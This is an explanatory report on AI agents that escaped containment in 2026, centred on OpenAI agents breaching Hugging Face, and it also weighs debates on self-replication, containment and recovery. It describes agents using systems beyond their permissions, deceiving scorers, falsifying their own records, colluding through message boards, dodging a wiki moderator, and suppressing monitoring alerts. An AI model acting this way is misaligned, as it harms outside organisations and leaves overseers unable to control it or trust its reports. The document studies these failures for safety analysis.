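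The agents nevertheless had to find a previously unknown flaw in the software that linked their sandbox to the internet, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Kumari reports in *How AI guardrails fell short in Hugging Face's AI-driven breach* that OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on finding other ways to get the answers. The agents pursued a goal that people had set, rather than an agenda of their own, but they used means that those people had not authorised.

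If negligence explains the incidents, better sandboxes should make similar break-outs from AI companies rarer, but they would not affect people who run open-weight models without a sandbox.

An AI's motive matters little to its immediate victims. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an AI asked to collect data might break into websites to get it, and that one asked to test a system's security might do so by breaking the system. Anthropic saw similar behavior when it gave several Claude agents ordinary programming tasks with conflicting instructions for the same piece of software. The agents deployed self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*.

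A Washington Post article summarised in enikos.gr's *Η πραγματική απειλή στο διαδίκτυο δεν είναι η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* argues that worrying about machines with independent goals distracts from people who use AI to attack each other. According to the FBI, hackers used an AI tool called ARTEX to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Watkins also considers criminals the more realistic threat in the near term. This is a good reason to put ordinary cybercrime first, but a criminal who releases a self-spreading AI may be unable to regain control of it.

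Motive matters more to whether an agent persists. An agent that breaks into a company to get a test answer has no obvious reason to stay once it has the answer, and it may stop when told to. If it had a lasting aim, it would have a reason to hide and to return after being removed. But someone could give it that aim by instructing it to survive, and a worm like WannaCry persists without having any aim.

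### Who gains from the warnings

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called Anthropic's October post on self-replication an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He added in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis.

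His suspicion is reasonable. A company that warns about the power of AI also advertises the power of its products, and it may look more responsible than its competitors. Anthropic has a further interest because its post concerns open-weight models, which compete with its products, though Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated banning them. The security industry also profits from alarm. Hutchins writes on MalwareTech that news sites and security companies talked for weeks about PromptLock, "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project that nobody had used in an attack.

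A company's interest affects how much its warning should count as evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. Let D be the claim that the danger is real and W the event that the company issues a warning. By Bayes' rule,

odds of D after W = odds of D before W × P(W | D) / P(W | not D)

If the company would issue the warning with 90% probability whether or not the danger were real, the fraction equals 1 and the warning should change nobody's mind. The warning should make people think the danger less likely only if the company is more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than about real ones.

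Anthropic also has reasons not to exaggerate the danger. A warning that leads to slower development or stricter rules could cost it money, and customers may hesitate to buy from an industry that calls its products dangerous. People who dismiss warnings can have interests too, since companies that build on open models would lose from restrictions on those models. It is therefore better to look at the evidence directly, and at work by people with less to gain from it. Guan and Blanchard's worm came largely from university researchers. Techdirt notes that METR took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack.

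Greg Notch, the technology chief of the security company Expel, objects more directly to Amodei's warning of an internet-wide botnet. He told Sabin that anyone can invent endless science-fiction plots without having to show how they could become reality. Anthropic's October post answered only part of this criticism, because it did not show how one would get from slow household devices to control of the entire internet.

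### Disasters that don't involve the whole internet

Vardi doubts the takeover story but does not find this very reassuring. He told CBS News that an incident like the one at Hugging Face could happen on a bigger scale, and that it could be a disaster without involving the whole internet. His main worry is an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, is also sceptical that agents could paralyse the internet, but he thinks they could in theory cut off a region by hacking a power station or using stolen login details to order it to shut down.

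If Vardi is right, the arguments about variety and scarce chips rule out less than they appear to. They make it unlikely that an AI could control everything, but to damage one chemical plant, it might need access to only a few machines for a few hours. Such an accident would be confined to one area, and people could stop the AI without first finding thousands of hidden copies.

Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks the likelihood of an AI spreading autonomously is unknown. She told Global News that it made sense to consider the possibility after three months of revelations about rogue AI activity, but she treats Anthropic's scenario as a hypothetical rather than a prediction.

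## The case that society could recover and keep the internet

A third group of writers accepts that an AI might spread through networked machines and do serious damage, but doesn't think people would have to give up the internet to get rid of it. They think the incident would be more like a great flood or a very large ransomware attack, which is expensive and sometimes kills people, but which societies recover from.

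This argument has four premises, which its supporters usually defend one at a time. Essential services can run for a while in a reduced mode. Disconnection comes in degrees, so people can cut off one device or one country without cutting off the world. Clean copies of software and data survive on offline disks and tapes. And defenders only have to keep an infection small, as they do with ordinary malware, not wipe it out.

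*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, makes the general case for planning around recovery. Jackson starts from Charles Perrow's argument that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly connected, however good the safety devices. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging incidents to become normal. He thinks that many possible futures lie between abundance and extinction, including some with incidents that cost billions of dollars but fall short of a national catastrophe. As incidents get more severe and spread more easily, the ability to withstand and recover from them might decide whether an organisation or even a state survives. Jackson assumes that these middle futures are possible, and he doesn't show that the worst ones can't happen.

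In money terms, even Amodei's botnet falls within this middle range. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so $500 billion of damage, not counting deaths, would be less than 0.5% of a year's output.

### Living with an infection

Zhou and Freeman's October post on self-replicating models ended with advice that fits this view. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, they recommended making devices harder to infect, but also preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". They imagined one form as a slow "digital slime mold" living on badly secured machines.

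People already live with something similar in botnets, which date from the early days of the internet and, as The Korea Times notes, are still around. Kimwolf, the network of hijacked TV boxes, included more than 1.8 million Android devices and briefly ranked above Google in a chart of the top websites, according to Cybernews, yet the internet kept working.

A simple model shows how an infection can persist without taking over. Suppose that V devices have a weakness and I of them are infected. Each infected device finds new victims at a rate proportional to the number of weak devices that are still clean. Defenders clean a fraction c of the infected devices every day, but a cleaned device can catch the infection again until somebody repairs its weakness. If k measures how easily the infection spreads, then

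dI/dt = kI(V − I) − cI

When V is larger than c/k, the infection levels off at V − c/k devices. When V is smaller, it dies out.

In an example with invented numbers, an infection spreads among a million vulnerable devices. It would at first double every three days if nobody cleaned anything, but defenders clean 10% of infected devices a day. The infection levels off at about 570,000 devices. If manufacturers and owners repair half a million of the vulnerable devices, it levels off at about 67,000. If they repair another 100,000, it dies out, even though nobody has hunted down every copy. This partly answers the argument about hidden copies, because a surviving copy can spread widely again only if it can still find enough vulnerable devices.

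According to NDTV, Zhou and Freeman want internet providers to spot unusual traffic and quarantine infected homes, as providers did with Mirai. This would raise c. They also want manufacturers to ship devices with safer settings, which would lower V. Britain already bans default passwords on connected devices.

The model's weak point is that it treats V as fixed. An adaptive worm would raise V again each time it found a new flaw, so defenders would have to keep making repairs just to hold the infection at the same level.

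Small outbreaks might even be useful. In *Darwin's LLMs*, a newsletter essay on AI and evolution, bturtel argues that early outbreaks could push people to build defences while they still have the advantage over AI. The worst case would be a late outbreak, after AI had stopped needing people but before people had built those defences. This seems right if people respond to early outbreaks, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to explain them away.

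### Disconnecting by degrees

The smallest useful disconnection is a single device or home. A company can also take its own network offline, a provider can cut off a group of customers, and a government can order providers to cut links with other countries. As Misra points out in CBS News, the internet can survive the loss of any part, so defenders can disconnect an infected part and the rest will keep carrying traffic.

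Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts such measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 covers measures up to shutting down a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down whole cloud regions, disrupting networks and disabling autonomous robots. Class 2 means shutting down critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should move to a higher class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. He would therefore reserve Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose power over their own future.

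He also distinguishes accidents from attacks. For accidents in which many AI systems react to each other faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading when the stock market falls. These can be reset quickly. In an attack, where an AI is working against the people trying to stop it, each restriction has to stay until they have checked that the threat is gone, which could take a long time.

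The steps may be less gradual in practice. Gruetzemacher thinks that an AI that had spread beyond one data centre would probably be in a great many places, so the authorities would have to jump from closing one facility to much wider restrictions. If it had moved onto household devices, closing data centres might not stop it. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) points out that the world depends on just a few providers for key computing services. Cutting off one of them could therefore stop services in places the AI had never reached.

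Officials may also be unable to use a shutdown switch in time. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied the case in which cutting the electricity would be most useful, a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that people can identify. They found that American officials could not cut the power both quickly and lawfully. If the companies refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts. On-site backup power had also kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

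### Reduced service and clean copies

Disconnection buys time only if people can live through it. A service that loses its network recovers if

time it can run in reduced mode > time to contain the AI + time to rebuild

If a water company can work its pumps by hand for 30 days, and containment takes ten days and rebuilding takes 15, the company has five days to spare. But if the same engineers have to rebuild three such companies one after another, they finish the second on day 40 and the third on day 55, both after the 30-day limit. An attack on many organisations at once is therefore much worse than the same number of attacks spread out over time.

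Gruetzemacher warns that even a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe shortages, because modern supply chains depend on it. He would start by preparing supplies of food, medicine and power. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their findings. Better preparation would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one.

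The premise about clean copies relies on the fact that software can't alter a disconnected disk. But it's hard to know whether the disk was clean when someone filled it. If a company keeps daily copies for 30 days and an intruder goes unnoticed for 45, every copy it still has was made after the break-in. Such delays are realistic, since some of the incidents that Transformer surveyed went undetected for weeks or months. Those copies would still be useful, because data such as a list of patients can't run by itself. Engineers can reinstall programs from the manufacturers' originals and then load only the data from the copies. They also have to fix the flaw that let the intruder in, or the rebuilt system will be as easy to enter as the old one.

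Gruetzemacher thinks people can start to recover without first destroying every copy of the AI. During containment, he writes, "survival in a contained state is permissible". But he wants them to neutralise the threat before lifting the restrictions, because otherwise they return to the conditions in which the trouble began. Systems should first restart in a safe mode that lets engineers check them.

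This is stricter than Zhou and Freeman's advice to prepare for replicators that persist, but the two positions concern different dangers. If slow AI worms are running on TV boxes, keeping whole networks offline until the last one is gone would do more harm than the worms. But it would be reckless to reconnect everything when an AI has just come close to disabling a power grid and copies of it are still running.

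For the second case, Gruetzemacher thinks that leaving some restrictions in place forever would be certain to work. People might restore electricity, for example, but never reconnect the networks. According to the third view, this retreat from the internet is unnecessary. The alternative is to replace the network and computing equipment, which he thinks would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone. He doubts that people would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival.

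### Copies that come back stronger

People who doubt that society could recover worry most about what a surviving copy of the AI might do. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits up its weights and hides the pieces on household devices. When a small program detects news reports that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, it reassembles the model and starts it with a prompt the AI wrote before its defeat. The AI would run very slowly, but it would start with information about how its first attempt failed.

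A model does not become more intelligent in storage, and the defenders have learned from the first attack. Copies that stay active are a bigger problem. Zhou and Freeman say that agents are getting better at passing adaptations to later copies, and *personality self replicators* warns that evolution could quickly make such agents more dangerous. A replicator could also download a better open-weight model whenever somebody published one. Society might hold the number of infected devices steady for years while the AI on them became far more capable.

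A case from 2026 shows how little an attacker may need to rebuild after a takedown. Trend Micro, a security company, obtained a month of logs from a Russian-speaking hacker who used Google's Gemini to help run a small botnet. The instructions for the whole control operation filled three text files of about 5 kilobytes. Trend Micro concluded that takedowns still work, but are less effective when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. Because a person was in charge, the case is evidence about how quickly attackers can rebuild, not about AI acting alone.

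### Tools that nobody can trust

Recovery also requires people to know which machines are clean, and they usually check by running software on other machines. If the AI controls those too, people can't trust the results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what AI can do, and that people must detect a problem before they can contain it.

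A government could also mistake ordinary faults for an attack by an AI, and do great harm by disconnecting systems in response. In November 2026, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and America's aviation regulator all had disruptions. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the Homeland Security Secretary repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible, while saying he was 98% certain that the incidents were not cyberattacks. Investigators linked the aviation problem to a router installation, JPMorgan reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a shortage of network capacity.

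If engineers can't trust their tools, they can start with equipment that has never been online and use it to check everything else. This is slow, and it uses up the time gained by reducing service. Using another AI to do the checking would be faster. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal for a "hunter/killer" AI that would track down a rogue one, but he notes that it would probably have to be as unrestricted as its target, which would leave people with two AI systems to worry about.

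### An AI that attacks the recovery

A sufficiently capable AI would try to stop people from rebuilding. It might corrupt the backups months before it did anything noticeable, or wreck the equipment engineers need to restart a power grid. It might also persuade somebody that it was safe to reconnect.

Drawing on other work at RAND, Gruetzemacher argues that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if their systems rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. He would give people physical controls that no hacker could bypass for shutting down power stations, and require two people to be present to restart them. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of fooling each person, it would have only a 1% chance of fooling both. But one convincing forged order might fool both, in which case the second person would add little protection. Physical controls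 also help only where somebody has installed them before the attack.

The strength of the case for recovery depends on how capable the AI is and how deeply it has established itself. Gruetzemacher uses these two factors to distinguish four kinds of hostile system. The last column shows what the premises about recovery imply for each.

| Kind of AI | Its situation | Prospect of recovery |
|---|---|---|
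| Nuisance | Resists shutdown, but lacks the ability or access to resist for long | Very good: people stop it and repair the damage |
| Swarm of replicating agents | Modestly capable copies on many cloud and household machines | Good: people keep the infection small and live with it |
| Capable AI that has just escaped | Still depends on machines that people can identify | Fair, if they act before it spreads |
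| Capable and entrenched AI | Widely spread, prepared for countermeasures, perhaps with money or physical assets | Poor, and possibly none |

Gruetzemacher himself distinguishes incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible, and he offers a recovery plan only for the first kind. Better security can make recovery possible in some incidents where it would otherwise be impossible, but he does not claim that it can do so in all of them. The third view is therefore strong when applied to the small models that Zhou and Freeman tested, but weak when applied to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

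Between those extremes, the answer depends on facts that people can investigate. If defenders clean and repair devices more slowly than an AI finds new ones, living with the infection is not an option. If hospitals and water systems can manage only a few days without their networks, even a successful disconnection could kill many people. How long a rebuild takes matters just as much, especially when thousands of organisations need one at once and some of their backups are bad. The answer also depends on whether governments can cut off part of the internet without bringing down the rest, and on how capable a model can become on the cheap hardware where it is hardest to find.

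## What AI agents have done after reaching the internet

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all said that their models got into outside systems without permission in 2026. The July attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of these incidents, because people with access to OpenAI's internal records wrote two long accounts of it, both published on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives the findings of an inquiry for the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

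### An impossible test

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to extract a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet connection and no authorised way to contact the others. But all the agents could install software from the same package service on OpenAI's internal network.

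Some of the tasks were impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of them, or 22%, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the way the task requires. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use in a more restricted form.

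OpenAI later found that it had accidentally rewarded the research model for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. Agents tried to probe the surrounding computer systems more often as that training went on. They were more likely to join in the cheating when their tasks were harder and when OpenAI gave them more computing time.

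### From a message board to an attack

On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the package service to leave a message asking other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. "We've found other agents!" one wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 13 July about 1,200 of them had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

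The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into the target programs. These flags would have passed, because OpenAI wasn't checking how the agents obtained them. But the agents had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check this, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive the scorer.

The agents had also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. The two reports differ slightly on why the agents turned to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they wanted to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted clues about how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. In both accounts, the agents turned to Hugging Face only to pass a test.

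On 10 July an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded files that made one of the company's servers reveal confidential information. By that afternoon they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and most of the agents then using the board had dropped their other projects to join in. About 700 took part. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they thought it would help the group.

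The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one server to having administrator access in several of Hugging Face's server clusters. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. They also collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. According to DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector*, the startup Parse later found nearly a million shortened web links that the agents had created to pass information around during the attack. Some of the links were part of attempts to search Hugging Face's private staff messages, though it isn't clear whether those attempts worked.

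A group of agents could do things that a single agent couldn't. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others persuaded agents that had almost used up their computing allowance to try experiments that could ruin those agents' own results but would give the rest useful information. Wijk and colleagues are less sure how much this coordination helped overall, because the agents also duplicated each other's work, got into conflicts and never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

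The agents did little damage compared with what their access allowed. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that they could change the company's private source code, but that Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets. They modified one private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached a released product. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised servers and replace its credentials. Adrien Carreira, an engineer who helped write the company's own reconstruction of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

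The attack died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents' access on 13 July.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's agents had been doing similar things for two months. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May agents had used the service to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

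On 27 June a security alarm went off. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it crashed. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, changed how agents logged in and blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw.

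On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. On 20 July it found credentials in the agents' files that matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and it then began shutting down the tests.

OpenAI began containing the agents 55 days after the first forbidden internet access on 26 May, 23 days after the June alarm, and nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's main systems. Those nine days were more than 16 times as long as the agents needed to get from one server to administrator access. The alarms had worked in June and early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI both missed and failed to act on. More sensitive monitoring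 would have fixed only the first problem.

The clean-up in early July was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used these to regain administrator access and move into part of OpenAI's cloud systems, where they made changes that may have exposed some internal equipment to the internet. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. OpenAI reported that all work on the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but six days later it found and shut down one more version running on its own machines.

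The agents also falsified records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the examples they found were small tests, and the agents meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. But investigators of a future incident may not be able to trust the logs. The transcripts were far too numerous for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

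### The German wiki

A separate group of OpenAI agents had already written about 18,000 posts on a public but little-used German programming wiki, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by independent researchers. The researchers think OpenAI had given the agents timed tasks that involved looking things up online. The agents were allowed to read websites but not write on them. They found a way around this restriction and used the wiki to share answers and methods of getting past their controls.

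A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and began deleting them. According to Business Today's *Thousands of OpenAI agents made 15,000 edits on German programming wiki*, the agents detected that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, so they made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ". Over several days the agents added roughly 400 pages daily, four times as many as the moderator removed. The posts stopped on 22 June, and the researchers believe OpenAI intervened after its employees found out. The moderator needed five more weeks to finish cleaning up.

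The agents persisted in a limited sense, because they kept their message board going while someone tried to remove it. But that person was working alone, deleting pages by hand for at least a few minutes each evening, and the problem ended once the activity at OpenAI stopped. The researchers made the incident public in September. AFP's *Thousands of OpenAI agents took over German website, researchers say* (2026) reports that one of them, Sydney Von Arx, accused OpenAI of knowing about the incident and failing to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it had mentioned incidents of this kind in a recent report.

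### Incidents at other companies

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a hacking test run by the security firm Irregular. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) relays Google's explanation that the model found public information online, guessed login details for sites it believed were part of the test, and stopped in all three cases. Google called this mistaken identity rather than misalignment, and said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal approached it about four months later. If Google's account is right, the case shows that a break-in can take little skill, and the model stopped without anyone having to intervene.

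Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations in wrongly configured tests dating back to April. One of the organisations was a business whose records Opus 4.7 deleted. In another of the incidents, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta has also said that its AI hacked into places it shouldn't have.

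The clearest sign that models other than OpenAI's also behave this way comes from an experiment in October. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested how agents running on Gemini 4 Argon would respond to an impossible task. It asked them to find the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, supposedly from FrontierMath, a test that belongs to the research organisation Epoch AI. It repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, but it didn't tell them to break into anything.

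On 20 October about 40 of these agents began probing Epoch's website for administrator logins and private test records. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed the activity and opened a "hotline" for agents to write to its staff. In three hours the hotline received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees, and the agents sent 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory discovered the activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

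The two organisations agreed to continue on a copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised that it was a copy and reached the real site. When Trajectory blocked one route, they found another. Like OpenAI's agents, they used a shared software service as a message board. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* says that Trajectory admitted it should have asked Epoch's permission and used stronger safeguards. The company suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek Interia's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026). Epoch has not independently confirmed which model the agents used, and AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) points out that the identification rests on Trajectory's word.

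Ordinary product safeguards may reduce such behavior, but they don't always prevent it. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its former level when they ran with the instructions and controls from its coding product. OpenAI also found that the product's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. But Trajectory's agents misbehaved with the safeguards in Google's commercial service turned on. The two results are compatible because the companies use different safeguards and Trajectory gave its agents an unusually insistent instruction, though an ordinary customer could write the same one.

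The table compares the four incidents with the fullest public accounts. It leaves out attacks that people directed, such as the theft of South Korean financial data with the ARTEX tool and the botnet that a Russian-speaking hacker ran with Gemini's help. These attacks are weak evidence of what agents do on their own, because a person chose the target and could start again after a setback.

| Incident | Intended internet access | What the agents reached | Time to detection | Damage | How it stopped |
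|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki, May–June | Reading only | A public wiki | Moderator noticed on 2 June, within weeks of the first posts | About 18,000 posts and tens of hours of clean-up | OpenAI probably intervened |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | None | Servers, private code, some private data and credentials | OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents entered the main systems | Stolen data and credentials; servers rebuilt | Many runs ended; Hugging Face cut access; OpenAI later shut down the tests |
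| Gemini at three companies, May | Could search online | Websites of three companies | Unclear; public after about four months | None described by Google | The model stopped, according to Google |
| Trajectory Labs' agents at Epoch AI, October | Open at first, then meant to reach only a copy of the site | Epoch's public website | Epoch noticed during the activity; Trajectory by the next morning | Tens of thousands of unwanted requests; no break-in to private systems reported | Trajectory suspended its tests |

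Epoch, an outside target, made the fastest detection in the table when it saw strange traffic on its website. Hugging Face and the wiki's moderator also noticed their intruders before they knew who was responsible. Developers have all the agents' records but may run tens of thousands of agents at once. People whose systems are attacked have a stronger reason to look.

### California's count

Nobody outside the companies knows how many such incidents there have been. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents targeted several other websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. DT Next quotes the company as saying it will need months to verify all the cases and notify the affected organisations.

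On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's staff that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also complained that the company had failed to give details of dozens of other incidents.

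The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and misleading the public about them. It also calls the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the public. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

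The figure of 80 comes from the state's account of what OpenAI told it, which no court has yet tested. Pusateri neither confirmed nor disputed it in statements to NPR and the Associated Press. The figure is also hard to interpret because losing control could mean that an agent posted a message on a website it was only allowed to read, or that it took over a company's servers. The rate depends on the number of test runs, since 80 incidents would be one in 125 if there were ten thousand runs but one in 125,000 if there were ten million. Still, if the count is roughly right, the Hugging Face attack was an extreme example of something that happened at OpenAI fairly often.

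### Whether the developers could still stop their agents

The attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence that AI agents can get into systems they are not meant to access. The agents escaped their sandbox through an unknown flaw, then broke into a technology company that had its own security staff. In the Gemini and Anthropic cases, models from other developers also entered the systems of real organisations. The wiki and the Epoch experiment are weaker evidence, since both involved websites that anyone could visit, and Epoch's private systems seem to have withstood more than 200 attempts on its test records.

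The damage in all these cases was modest. Anthropic's model destroyed some of a company's records, and Hugging Face had to replace servers and credentials. None of the agents was trying to cause harm, so the cases are weak evidence of what an agent with the same access could do if it tried to. At Hugging Face, such an agent could at least have tampered with source code.

Persistence is harder to judge, because what remained was mostly programs and keys that the agents had left behind, not the AI itself. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents installed a small program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. The models that wrote the instructions stayed on OpenAI's machines, so the program was useless once Hugging Face cut the connection. Inside OpenAI, however, keys left behind by agents let a different model regain administrator access days later. Shutting down a model therefore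 doesn't necessarily undo its work, because any later agent that finds the same keys or notes can continue it, even if nobody trained it to do so.

The agents also got back online a day after OpenAI resumed its tests in July. OpenAI had restarted the tests itself, with models that had learned similar habits, so the agents didn't have to survive a shutdown. No agent in these cases is known to have kept running after its developer decided to switch it off, and Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical in October.

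According to the Associated Press's report on the California complaint, OpenAI said in early October that it had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company whose agents do this still owns the machines and can cut their power, but it may not find out that it needs to shut them down.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent further incidents. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, which would have given an agent ample time to copy a model out of a data centre if it could access the weights. The agents in July had no obvious reason to try, since a copy of themselves on somebody else's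 computer would not have improved their test scores.

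## Whether an AI can copy itself and run on other people's machines

The agents that attacked Hugging Face never tried to install a model there, so researchers have had to test whether a model could run on someone else's computer. Since 2025 they have told agents to replicate, given them machines to spread to, and counted how often they succeeded. In each experiment, they made at least one difficult step easy.

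### The first tests

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into four abilities: getting resources such as money, stealing a model's weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running for a long time. It tests five leading models on 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. Oliver Sourbut, who later distinguished breaking out from full escape, was a co-author.

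The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. The score is lenient, because a model passes a task if at least one of ten attempts works. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and the attempts are independent, then

P(at least one success in ten) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

The chance of at least one success in ten tries reaches 50% when the chance of success on each try is only about 6.7%. The models AISI tested could rent a cloud server, write a self-spreading program and copy weights past simple security. They had trouble passing companies' identity checks on new customers and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. AISI cautioned that an agent that passes the separate tests may still fail to replicate from start to finish.

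A month earlier, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could make a working copy of themselves without human help, though they did not have to break into another computer. The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) treats copying a file on one machine and copying it to a neighbouring machine as different levels of replication, because the second is far more complex and a better indicator of the risk. Eight leading models completed 26 of the benchmark's 40 model-task combinations.

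### Breaking in and installing a model

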